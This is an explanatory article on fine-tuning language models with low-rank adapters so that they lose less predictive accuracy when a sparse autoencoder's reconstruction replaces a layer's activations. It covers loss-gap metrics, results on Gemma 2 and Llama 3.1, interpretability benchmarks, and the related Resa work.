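# Low-rank adaptation of language models around sparse autoencoders (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025)

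## The loss added by inserting a sparse autoencoder, and how to measure it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that interpretability researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into pieces they can label. The sum of these pieces doesn't quite match the original activity, so the model predicts text worse when it runs on that sum instead. In January 2025, Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark of MIT proposed low-rank adaptation around the SAE, which fine-tunes the language model to reduce this loss in performance.

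A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities in layers. At each token, a layer takes in a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes on an altered one. These vectors are the model's activations. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders concerns the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, so replacing it at one layer in effect replaces everything the earlier layers have computed.

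Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text, and its unit is the nat. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and 0.693 nats if it gave it a probability of 0.50.

### What the autoencoder computes

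Single entries in an activation vector rarely correspond to anything a person can name. SAEs rest on the idea that the vector is approximately a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a very large stock of them. An SAE has two halves, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write in the standard form:

encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

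Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. The vector f has many more entries than x, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is the strength of one latent on the current token. A latent is a learned feature with its own direction in activation space (a column of W_dec). The average number of nonzero entries per token is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with target L0s from 10 to 150.

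The function σ makes f sparse, and the two versions relevant here are TopK and JumpReLU. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and values below it become zero, while values above it are unchanged. If four latents have raw values of 3.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps the first three. The number JumpReLU keeps varies from token to token, so L0 for a JumpReLU SAE is an average that depends on the thresholds, whereas k fixes L0 for a TopK SAE.

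TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both learn by reconstructing activations from a large body of text. The TopK training loss is essentially the squared distance between x and x̂, because the architecture already enforces sparsity (Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary term to keep latents from permanently ceasing to activate). JumpReLU training adds a penalty equal to a constant λ times the number of active latents. This penalty is hard to optimize because a small change to a threshold usually switches no latent on or off, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues addressed this by using an approximate gradient for values close to the threshold. Earlier SAEs instead penalized the total strength of the latents, which is easier to train but pushes every strength below its proper value and makes the reconstruction worse.

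For a given training method and number of latents, a sparser SAE generally reconstructs less accurately, so researchers compare SAEs at equal L0. But a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy does not guarantee a better SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

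### Measuring the gap

Squared distance is a poor guide to how much of the model's behavior a reconstruction preserves. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the model Qwen-2.5-7B. A few enormous activation values there put almost all of the variance along a single direction. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance and still left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A more direct test is to run the model on the reconstructions and see how well it predicts:

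1. Run the original model on text and record its average cross-entropy. This is the base loss.
2. Run it again on the same text, but stop at the chosen layer.
3. Pass each activation vector there through the SAE and put the reconstruction in its place.
4. Run the remaining layers on the reconstructions and record the new average. This is the inserted loss, L_SAE.
5. Subtract the base loss from the inserted loss. The difference is the loss gap.

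Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this added loss "delta LM loss", and Delisle and Tan call it "splice cost". The details of the evaluation can also differ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for instance, used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens, such as those that mark the start and end of a sequence.

A remedy for the gap gets its own score, the share of the gap recovered:

share recovered = (inserted loss before − inserted loss after) / (inserted loss before − base loss)

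The base loss in this formula is always that of the original model, even if the remedy changes the model.

In an invented example with a single token, the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 0.693 nats. Inserting the SAE lowers the probability to 0.40 and raises the loss to 0.916, a gap of 0.223 nats. A remedy that recovers 40% of the gap lowers the loss by 0.089 nats to 0.827, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.437. Because the loss is logarithmic, this remedy recovers only about 37% of the lost probability. Averaged over many tokens, a gap of 0.223 nats means that the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities is a fifth lower than without the SAE.

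Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens. For example, the original model might give the correct token a probability of 0.50 and two wrong tokens 0.40 and 0.10. If inserting the SAE swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss gap is zero even though the model's predictions have changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over every possible next token, where p is the token's original probability and q is its probability with the SAE inserted. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and in this example it is 0.416 nats.

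Many papers report another percentage that is easy to confuse with the share of the gap recovered. It compares the SAE with zero-ablation, which means replacing the activations with zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a typical definition:

cross-entropy recovered = (zeroed loss − inserted loss) / (zeroed loss − base loss)

Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that nearly any SAE scores well by comparison. Suppose the base loss is 3.0 nats, the loss with the SAE inserted is 3.2, and the loss with the residual stream zeroed is 13.0. The SAE then recovers 9.8 of the 10 nats lost by zeroing, a score of 98%. Halving the loss the SAE adds would raise the score only to 99%.

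Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran into this problem in 2024 with an SAE that was very large for its time, with 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It scored 98.2% against zero-ablation. They preferred to measure the damage by how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. With the SAE inserted at a single layer, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This estimate covers one SAE and may not hold for others, but it shows that an SAE can score 98.2% and still make the model much worse.

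### Why the gap matters

The added loss matters because researchers use the SAE's latents to explain what the model does, and whatever the reconstruction drops is missing from the explanation. If the dropped part affects the predictions, the latents alone can't account for the original model's behavior. The loss doesn't affect ordinary text generation, since a model like GPT-4 can run without the SAE.

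Studies of circuits make the omission visible. A circuit is a small subnetwork that accounts for a particular behavior, such as choosing between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits out of SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small open model. To keep the account exact, they wrote each activation as the reconstruction plus an error term:

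x = x̂ + ε(x)

Marks and colleagues then added the error terms to the circuit as separate nodes alongside the latents. An error node is a whole vector with no label, so it keeps the arithmetic correct but explains nothing. The errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes still explained most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. But removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Removing the errors in the outputs of individual components did less harm.

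The error also complicates experiments that edit a latent to find out what it does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) explains that replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction both changes the latent and removes the error term. The measured effect therefore combines the two changes. Adding the error back after the edit isolates the effect of the latent, but keeps the unexplained part of the activation in the model. An SAE with a smaller gap would reduce this drawback.

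An SAE's reconstruction error can harm a model's predictions more than a random error of the same size. Wes Gurnee found this in March 2024 when he tested GPT-2 small with residual-stream SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained. For each activation, he measured the distance between the reconstruction and the original, then picked a random point at the same distance from the original. He substituted each in turn, over 2 million tokens, and compared the predictions. The SAE reconstructions raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much as the random points did, and the ratio for KL divergence was similar. The difference remained when he made the substitution at a single token, so it was not just due to errors building up over a sequence. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio for KL divergence was much smaller, from 0.9 to 1.7.

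Gurnee called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the comparison and confirmed his result, but argued that his random points were too easy a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a displacement spread evenly over all directions mostly falls where the model is insensitive. So they built displacements more like real variation, for example by subtracting one real activation from another. On average, the SAE errors did about as much damage as these displacements, though the comparison varied a good deal from layer to layer. This explains most of Gurnee's result, but it doesn't show that the error is harmless, because an error that does about as much damage as a realistic change in the activations could well contain information that the model uses.

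### Changing the autoencoder or changing the model

One can shrink the gap by changing either the SAE or the language model. Most of the research has changed the SAE and left the language model as it is. TopK and JumpReLU both came from attempts to improve reconstruction at the same L0, and SAEs with more latents also reconstruct better. End-to-end SAEs are trained on the model's output as well as, or instead of, its activations.

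The alternative is to change the model so that its activations suit an SAE better. Peter Lai and Stefan Heimersheim, in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, did this from the start of training. They trained a four-layer model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with an SAE before and after every layer. They added the SAEs' training losses to the model's prediction loss, so that the model learned both to predict text and to produce activations that a sparse code could capture. They had to scale the reconstruction term by the size of the activations, since otherwise the model could have lowered it by shrinking its activations. They then trained fresh SAEs on the finished model to check that the model itself had changed. At equal L0, inserting these SAEs added less loss at most layers than inserting SAEs trained on an ordinary model, though at the third layer the result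 was less dependable and occasionally worse. The added losses did not make the model's own predictions worse.

Lai and Huang also proposed training models and SAEs together, in 2024. This approach would require retraining existing models with SAEs attached, and Lai and Heimersheim themselves expected few people to do this unless interpretability was the overriding aim. Their evidence also comes from a toy model that easily overfits its small dataset. Chen, Engels and Tegmark also changed the model, but they started with one that was already trained and a finished SAE. They kept the SAE frozen and fine-tuned only a small set of weights added to the model.

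## How to adapt the model around a frozen autoencoder, and how much loss this recovers

The weights added to the model are LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA is a way to fine-tune a large model with little compute, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *LoRA* to fit one general model to many separate tasks. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use it to help the model keep making its original predictions after an SAE's output replaces one layer's activations.

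### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Each matrix W₀ multiplies an incoming vector x to produce a new vector W₀x. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B:

W₀x becomes W₀x + ABx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The adapter's rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. In an adapter of rank 1, B computes a single weighted sum of the entries of x, and A adds one fixed vector to the output, scaled by that sum. An adapter of rank 64 computes 64 such sums and adds 64 such vectors.

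Gemma-2-2B, the Google model in most of the tests, has activation vectors with 2,304 entries. A weight matrix of 2,304 by 2,304 has 5,308,416 entries, all of them frozen. At rank 64, A and B together have 64 × (2,304 + 2,304) = 294,912 entries to train. The count grows in proportion to the rank:

| Rank | Trained weights for one 2,304 × 2,304 matrix | Compared with the frozen matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
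| 1 | 4,608 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 18,432 | 0.35% |
| 16 | 73,728 | 1.4% |
| 64 | 294,912 | 5.6% |
| 256 | 1,179,648 | 22% |

Hu and colleagues set one of the two matrices to zero at the start of training and fill the other with random numbers. Their product is then zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes it. With an SAE inserted, the loss therefore starts at exactly its value without the adapter.

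Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a trained model to a task requires only a low-rank change to its weights, which would explain why training so few weights can be enough. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. That finding concerns tasks such as summarizing conversations, so it doesn't guarantee that a low-rank change can make up for an SAE's errors.

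LoRA also saves memory, because the training algorithm doesn't need to keep running statistics for the frozen weights. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, one can add AB to W₀ and store the sum as one matrix, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting AB restores the original weights. A researcher could therefore use the original model for everyday use and the adapted one only for work with the SAE.

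### Training the adapters

The procedure starts from a language model and an SAE that are both already trained.

1. Insert the SAE after layer ℓ, and freeze both its weights and the model's.
2. Choose which layers to adapt. In each of them, add a pair of matrices A and B to the weight matrices of the attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and of the MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately.
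3. Run the original model on some text, without the SAE or the adapters, and take its probabilities for the next token at every position. Call this distribution y.
4. Run the adapted model on the same text with the SAE inserted. The reconstruction replaces the activation after layer ℓ, and the remaining layers compute a new distribution ŷ from it.
5. Measure the KL divergence between the two distributions, and adjust the adapters by gradient descent to reduce it.
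6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on more text.

In symbols, with Θ standing for all the adapter matrices together, the training looks for

argmin over Θ of KL(ŷ, y)

In the usual notation, this order weights each token by its probability with the SAE inserted, while the definition in the previous section uses the original probability. The two versions give different numbers, but both are zero only when the distributions are equal.

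The target y is the original model's next-token distribution. Chen and colleagues could instead have trained the adapters on the actual next token, as in ordinary fine-tuning. That would lower the cross-entropy loss more directly, but some of the improvement might come from learning patterns in the training text that are unrelated to the SAE. Matching the original model makes this much less likely. It also penalizes changes in how the model divides probability among the incorrect tokens, which cross-entropy on the actual next token does not.

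### Which layers to adapt

The type of SAE determines which layers one can adapt without changing how many latents are active. Adapters after the SAE never change this number because they can't affect the SAE's input, so every latent has the same strength on every token as in the original model.

Adapters before the SAE change its input, which can change how many latents are active in a JumpReLU SAE because its thresholds are fixed. The four latents in the earlier example have raw values of 3.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. With every threshold at 0.5, JumpReLU keeps three of them. If earlier adapters tripled all four values, the last would rise to 0.6 and JumpReLU would keep all four. More active latents generally mean a better reconstruction and a lower KL divergence, so training could lower the loss by making the SAE less sparse. The comparison would then no longer be at equal L0. Chen and colleagues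 therefore adapt only the layers after a JumpReLU SAE.

In this example, a TopK SAE with k = 2 keeps two latents whatever the adapters do. Chen and colleagues therefore adapt all layers when using TopK SAEs, and enforce the limit of k during training.

When only the layers after the autoencoder have adapters, the reconstruction error stays the same, and the loss falls only because those layers make better use of the reconstruction. When earlier layers also have adapters, the activations can change so that k latents capture them more easily.

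### Results with one autoencoder

For their main tests, Chen and colleagues used the SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models released in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). These are JumpReLU SAEs, so they added adapters only to the layers after the SAE. They trained the adapters on 15 million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and evaluated them on another million unseen tokens.

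In all of these tests, the adapters closed between 30% and 55% of the loss gap. The remaining gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities was 1% to 16% lower than in the original model, depending on the setting.

Chen and colleagues varied one property of the SAE or the model at a time, and repeated each test with adapters of rank 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256:

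| What varied | What stayed the same | Where the adapters recovered the largest share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, up to about 400 | Layer 12, about 16,000 latents | Low L0 |
| Number of latents, from about 16,000 to about 500,000 | Layer 12, L0 of 68 | Fewest latents |
| Layer, from 6 to 18 | L0 of 68, about 16,000 latents | Layer 9, with little difference between layers |
| Model size: 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | About 16,000 latents, L0 close to 70 | Largest model |

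For the first result, the paper reports the largest gains at "lower sparsity", which would ordinarily mean SAEs with more active latents. Here it seems to mean a lower L0, and so a sparser SAE, because the chart of these results has an axis labelled "Sparsity (L0)". This reading fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the gains are larger for these SAEs because the loss gap was larger to begin with, since sparser SAEs generally have larger gaps.

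Chen, Engels and Tegmark suggest the same explanation for SAEs with few latents and for larger models: the starting gap is larger, so there is more loss to recover. This readily explains a larger gain in nats, but less obviously a larger percentage, because the percentage already divides by the starting gap. To explain the percentage too, a large gap would have to contain proportionally more of the damage that adapters can repair. This may well be true, but the tests don't separate the size of the gap from L0, the number of latents or the size of the model.

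An SAE that recovers a larger share of its loss gap can also end with a larger gap. In an invented example, adaptation halves the gap of a very sparse SAE from 0.30 to 0.15 nats, and closes 30% of the gap of a less sparse one, from 0.05 to 0.035 nats. The sparser SAE gains ten times as much, but its remaining gap is still more than four times as large. Adaptation improves the trade-off between sparsity and loss, so a researcher can use a sparser SAE than before for the same loss.

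The trend with model size matters most for practical use, since people mainly want to interpret large models. Chen and colleagues call it "extremely promising", but it is based on only three model sizes, and the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

The SAE's layer made little difference. Chen and colleagues mention that middle layers may have richer representations, which are harder to capture with an SAE trained only to reconstruct its own layer. An SAE at layer 18 also leaves fewer later layers to adapt than one at layer 6, which complicates the comparison, but probably only a little, because adapters on just the next layer achieve most of the improvement.

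Higher ranks reliably gave a lower loss, even up to rank 256, which trains 256 times as many adapter weights as rank 1. The adapters also had not fully converged after 15 million tokens. These results suggest that the 30% to 55% range reflects how much training Chen and colleagues did, and that training larger adapters for longer would close more of the gap, though it is unknown how much more.

Fifteen million tokens is very little compared with the 2 trillion on which Google trained Gemma-2-2B, according to its technical report on Gemma 2. That is about 130,000 times as many. Chen and colleagues assume 6 trillion, or 400,000 times as many, and estimate that their method is about 10 million times faster than training a model and its SAEs together from scratch, as Lai and Heimersheim did with their toy model. They get this figure by also dividing by 0.03, because the adapters contain at most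 3% as many weights as the model. This second step overstates the speedup, because each training step still runs text through the whole model and passes gradients back through the frozen layers that have adapters. When Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-3, LoRA was only about 25% faster, even though it trained far less than 3% of the weights. The reduction in computation is therefore much closer to 130,000-fold than to 10 million-fold.

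### Results with several autoencoders at once

One SAE shows what the model represents at one layer, so researchers need SAEs at several layers to trace how latents at one layer affect latents at another. The errors then grow quickly, because every SAE after the first receives activations that earlier reconstructions have already distorted and adds errors of its own. The circuits that Marks and colleagues built avoided this only by including the error terms as unexplained nodes.

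Chen and colleagues tested whether adaptation could keep the loss down without error terms. They inserted from 1 to 15 SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and trained adapters with all the SAEs in place. They used the same training objective as with a single SAE and again trained for 15 million tokens. The SAEs came from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), and each had 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50.

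Chen and colleagues report total losses here, not gaps. Calculating the share recovered also requires the base loss, which they draw as a line on their chart without printing its value. It is possible to set limits, however. With one SAE, the adapted model reached a loss of 2.25 nats. If the adapted model with an SAE predicts no better than the original model without one, the base loss is at most 2.25. The table shows the share recovered for a base loss of 2.25 and, for comparison, for a base loss of 2.00:

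| Number of SAEs | Layers | Loss before | Loss after | Share recovered if base loss is 2.25 | Share recovered if base loss is 2.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 2.25 | 100% | 58% |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 | 85% | 71% |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 9.88 | 2.94 | 91% | 88% |
| 7 | Every fourth, 4 to 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 | 91% | 87% |
| 10 | Every third, 3 to 30 | 9.89 | 3.36 | 85% | 83% |
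| 15 | Every second, 2 to 30 | 11.00 | 5.78 | 60% | 58% |

The share of loss recovered with one SAE depends almost entirely on the base loss, so the test gives little information about that share. But the base loss hardly matters with five or more SAEs, because the starting losses are so high. Chen and colleagues point out that a loss of almost 10 nats is worse than that of a unigram model, which ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. With 15 SAEs, the unadapted model did only slightly better than assigning equal probability to every token in Llama's vocabulary, which would give a loss of about 11.8 nats.

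Adaptation recovers much of the loss that inserting SAEs adds. The adapted model with three SAEs had a lower loss (2.45) than the unadapted model with one (2.60). But a large share is easier to recover when the model has almost stopped working, and the remaining increase in loss is still substantial. With seven SAEs, the adapted model's loss is at least 0.53 nats above the original model's 2.25, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct tokens is at least 41% lower. With 15 SAEs, at fewer than half of the model's layers, the adapted model still predicts very badly.

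Before adaptation, five SAEs raised the loss more than seven did, and the loss with five was still slightly higher afterwards. The loss therefore depends on more than the number of SAEs. The two sets share only layers 12 and 24, so some layers or combinations of layers may be much more sensitive than others. Layer 30, which is in the set of five but not the set of seven, can't be the whole explanation, because the set of three also includes it and had a far lower loss. Chen and colleagues tested only one set of layers for each number of SAEs, so it is hard to say how the loss grows as SAEs are added.

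The single-SAE result also fits poorly with an earlier measurement by He and colleagues, who found that one of their SAEs with the same number of latents, at layer 15, added 0.162 nats to the loss. If the SAE that Chen and colleagues used at layer 16 had added that much, the base loss would be about 2.44 nats, and the adapted model with the SAE would predict better than the original model without it. More likely, the SAE added more to the loss in the later test, possibly because the text was different. If the adapted model really did beat the original, some of the fall in loss would be ordinary improvement at predicting the text, and the percentages in the table would not measure only the recovery of loss the SAE had added.

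With several SAEs in the model, almost every adapter sits before at least one of them. If the number of active latents weren't fixed, the adapters could lower the loss partly by activating more latents. Chen et al. therefore treat the Llama Scope SAEs as TopK SAEs. He et al. trained these SAEs with TopK, but afterwards replaced the limit with a threshold, chosen so that 50 latents would be active on average. With a threshold, the number can change with the input. The average number of active latents (L0) rose from 50 to 55 on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as those in training. Keeping only the top 50 latents during training and evaluation would prevent such changes, and Chen et al. describe this as their general procedure for TopK SAEs.

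Chen and colleagues consider the method "extremely promising for circuit analysis" because of these losses. A lower loss makes it more practical to trace connections between latents without error nodes. They did not analyze a circuit, however, and they leave it to future work to test whether circuits found this way are more faithful to the model's behavior.

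## How to check that the adapted model is more useful and still faithful

A lower loss shows that the adapted model predicts text better when it runs on an SAE's reconstructions, but not that the latents have become more useful to researchers. For instance, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on several interpretability tests than other SAEs with a similar cross-entropy. A lower loss also doesn't show that an explanation of the adapted model holds for the original. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the latents, the effects of editing them, and the model's general abilities.

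### Tests of the latents

Chen and colleagues used SAEBench to test the latents of a single TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with rank-64 adapters in all of the model's layers. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built this suite because earlier work mostly judged SAEs by measures of unclear practical relevance.

Two of the tests measure how well setting a few latents to zero removes a concept. Both use probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in the model's activations. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe. For example, if every doctor in the probe's training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, a probe for profession will partly rely on gender. The test zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender, then measures how well the same probe identifies professions in balanced data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines the score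 so that 1 means zeroing the latents recovers all the accuracy lost to the bias, and 0 means it recovers none.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It zeroes the latents that most affect one probe, then subtracts the other probes' average drop in accuracy from that probe's drop. If the probe for nurses lost 25 percentage points and the others lost 2 on average, the score for nurses would be 0.23. A high score means that the latents affect one concept and have little effect on related ones.

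The number of latents set to zero can vary in both tests. Adaptation improved TPP at every number Chen and colleagues tried. Most of the gain in SCR came at 100 latents, where the score rose from 0.400 to 0.526.

Two other scores were flat or slightly worse. In the automated interpretability test, one language model writes a description of a latent and another uses it to predict where the latent will activate. The absorption test checks for latents that fail to activate where they should because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" if another latent covers that word.

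The gains in SCR and TPP must come from the adapters before the SAE, because both tests use activations at the SAE's own layer, which later adapters can't affect. The main loss tests, which used JumpReLU SAEs, adapted only later layers, so adaptation would have left all four scores unchanged, apart from random variation. The 30% to 55% recovery of the loss gap in those tests is therefore no evidence that the latents improved.

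SCR and TPP are also the least trustworthy parts of SAEBench. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends avoiding these two. He trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so he could measure how well each SAE recovered those features. When SCR zeroed 100 latents, its scores had a slightly negative correlation with feature recovery (−0.15). With 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64. Even with 10 latents, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more latents, TPP scores fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B received more training.

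The SCR gain of 0.126 is probably more than random noise. Chanin repeated the tests with different random seeds on another Gemma-2-2B SAE and estimated the smallest reliable difference between two single runs. For SCR, it was 0.031 with 10 latents and 0.086 with 500. TPP is much noisier when it zeroes few latents. With 50, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so adaptation would have to nearly double the score for the gain to be reliable. Improvement at every setting is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger sets of latents generally include the smaller ones.

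Chanin's audit doesn't directly refute Chen and colleagues' result, because he compared different SAEs on the same model and they compared the same SAE on two versions of a model. But a test that can rank a perfect SAE below ordinary ones is poor evidence that adaptation improved the latents. The most reliable test in the audit would be a better way to compare the latents before and after adaptation. It trains a classifier on a handful of latents and averages its accuracy over 113 datasets. Chen and colleagues first released their paper in January 2025, and SAEBench's developers added this test after publishing the suite that March.

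The automated interpretability score stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring because adapters in earlier layers could have made the latents harder to describe. But a latent could have changed meaning without lowering the score, because new descriptions are written each time the test is run. One could check for this by testing how well descriptions from the original model predict when the latents activate in the adapted one.

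### Steering with a latent

Steering means changing a model's output by strengthening a concept in its activations. In its usual form, it adds a multiple of the latent's direction:

x becomes x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is the latent's direction, and α sets the strength. If the latent represents a topic, increasing α should make the model write more about that topic, though too large a value makes the text incoherent. Unlike SCR and TPP, steering depends on how later layers respond to the edited activation, so adapters after the SAE can improve it. They might help because training fits those layers to activations that are sums of the SAE's directions.

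Chen and colleagues tested four latents using 500 examples. Adaptation raised the steering scores by 0.44 to 2.50 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These gains are small, and four latents is a very small sample from an SAE with thousands. Steering with SAEs is also weak to begin with. Chanin cites a 2025 comparison in which Wu and colleagues found that it worked less well than prompting the model, or than adding the difference between the model's average activations on two kinds of text.

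### General abilities with the autoencoder inserted

Next-token loss averages over all kinds of text, so it can hide damage to particular abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran standard benchmarks on the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. One was MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

The original Gemma-2-2B answered 49.3% of the questions correctly. Inserting the SAE lowered this to 44.2%, and adaptation raised it to 45.8%. Adaptation recovered 1.6 of the 5.1 percentage points lost, or about 31%, which is near the bottom of the range for the loss gap. Guessing would give 25%. The SAE removed about a fifth of the original model's margin over guessing before adaptation and about a seventh afterwards.

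With this many questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points, so the improvement is probably real. But most of the drop in score remains. The adapted model still gets some questions wrong that the original gets right, so a researcher using it to study how it answers such questions would miss those correct answers.

### General abilities with the autoencoder removed

Chen and colleagues also tested the models with the adapters in place but no SAE. In the abstract of their January 2025 preprint, they wrote that their method improves results "without harming general language model capabilities". The abstract of the version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, omits these words. The 9-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 70.0% to 68.8%, which contradicts the preprint's claim. This drop is about twice the standard error expected for a difference between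 two independent scores. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Some loss is unsurprising, because the adapters were trained on SAE reconstructions and now receive ordinary activations. The loss matters little in practice, since anyone who removes the SAE can remove the adapters too.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, deliberately removed the SAE and kept the adapters. They wanted to improve the reasoning of R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. They first trained an SAE on a source model's activations as it processed questions and their final answers. The source was either R1-Distill itself or a version whose reasoning had already been improved by reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). They then inserted the SAE into R1-Distill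 and trained adapters to match the model's original predictions, much as Chen and colleagues had done.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks. Every row but the first is a version of R1-Distill trained on the same set of questions, a dataset called STILL:

| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Original R1-Distill | 41.18% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, without an SAE | 39.00% |
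| Reinforcement learning | 48.16% |
| Adapters trained with a general-purpose SAE | 44.99% |
| Adapters trained with an SAE fine-tuned on the reinforcement-learning model | 47.28% |
| Adapters trained with a new SAE for R1-Distill itself | 48.06% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the SAE extracts reasoning abilities and passes them to the model, at a training cost of about a dollar. Their main evidence that the SAE is necessary is a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, but the two methods also differ in training objective. Their data give only the answer where R1-Distill would normally write out its reasoning. Fine-tuning on that text could teach the model to skip the reasoning, whereas training it to match its own predictions would not. This could explain the difference in results even if the SAE's latents contained nothing special about reasoning.

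An informative control would insert an SAE with random weights, or add noise as large as a real SAE's error. If the model improved as much as it does with the real SAE, the benefit would come from training it to cope with a disturbance. Leaving out the SAE wouldn't be a good control, because the outputs being compared would be identical. The KL divergence would be zero from the start, and the adapters would learn nothing.

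Other results in *Resa* give reason to suspect this. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure at 26 layers, training a version with an SAE at each one. All the versions scored between 45.48% and 49.42%, higher than the original R1-Distill. They also counted each layer's "reasoning features", meaning latents that activate on the markers around the model's reasoning and nowhere else in a standard prompt. The highest-scoring layer, 18, had none. Layer 19 had the most, five, and scored 47.66%. Across all 26 layers, the correlation between the number of these features and the score is about −0.2.

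Wang and colleagues argue that the overall pattern matters more than any single layer. They fitted three bell curves to the feature counts and three to the scores, and found the centers at similar layers. But the scores differ by only four points, so they are almost flat across the layers. Three curves fitted to a flat distribution would also have centers near the beginning, middle and end. The features may also have little to do with reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) presents tests in which many supposed reasoning features were better explained as responses to particular words or styles.

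The scores are noisy too. Two of the six benchmarks are mathematics exams with only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.56 points. On a second dataset, Wang and colleagues evaluated the model at ten points during training. Its average score ranged from 40.87% to 48.95%, and they reported the highest. The ten scores averaged 44.6%, which is still higher than the original model's 41.18%, but by less than half as much as the reported score. No independent group appears to have replicated the result. At most, *Resa* suggests that adapters trained around an SAE can sometimes improve a model after the SAE is removed, for reasons that remain unclear.

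### Whether the explanation still fits the original model

The main objection to adapting the model is that researchers then explain a changed model instead of the original they wanted to understand. Chen and colleagues reply that, with the SAE inserted, the adapted model's outputs and later activations are closer to the original's than the unadapted model's are. This is a fair reply, because inserting an SAE already changes how a model behaves. Researchers who skip the adaptation are therefore also studying a changed model, and it matches the original less closely on these measures.

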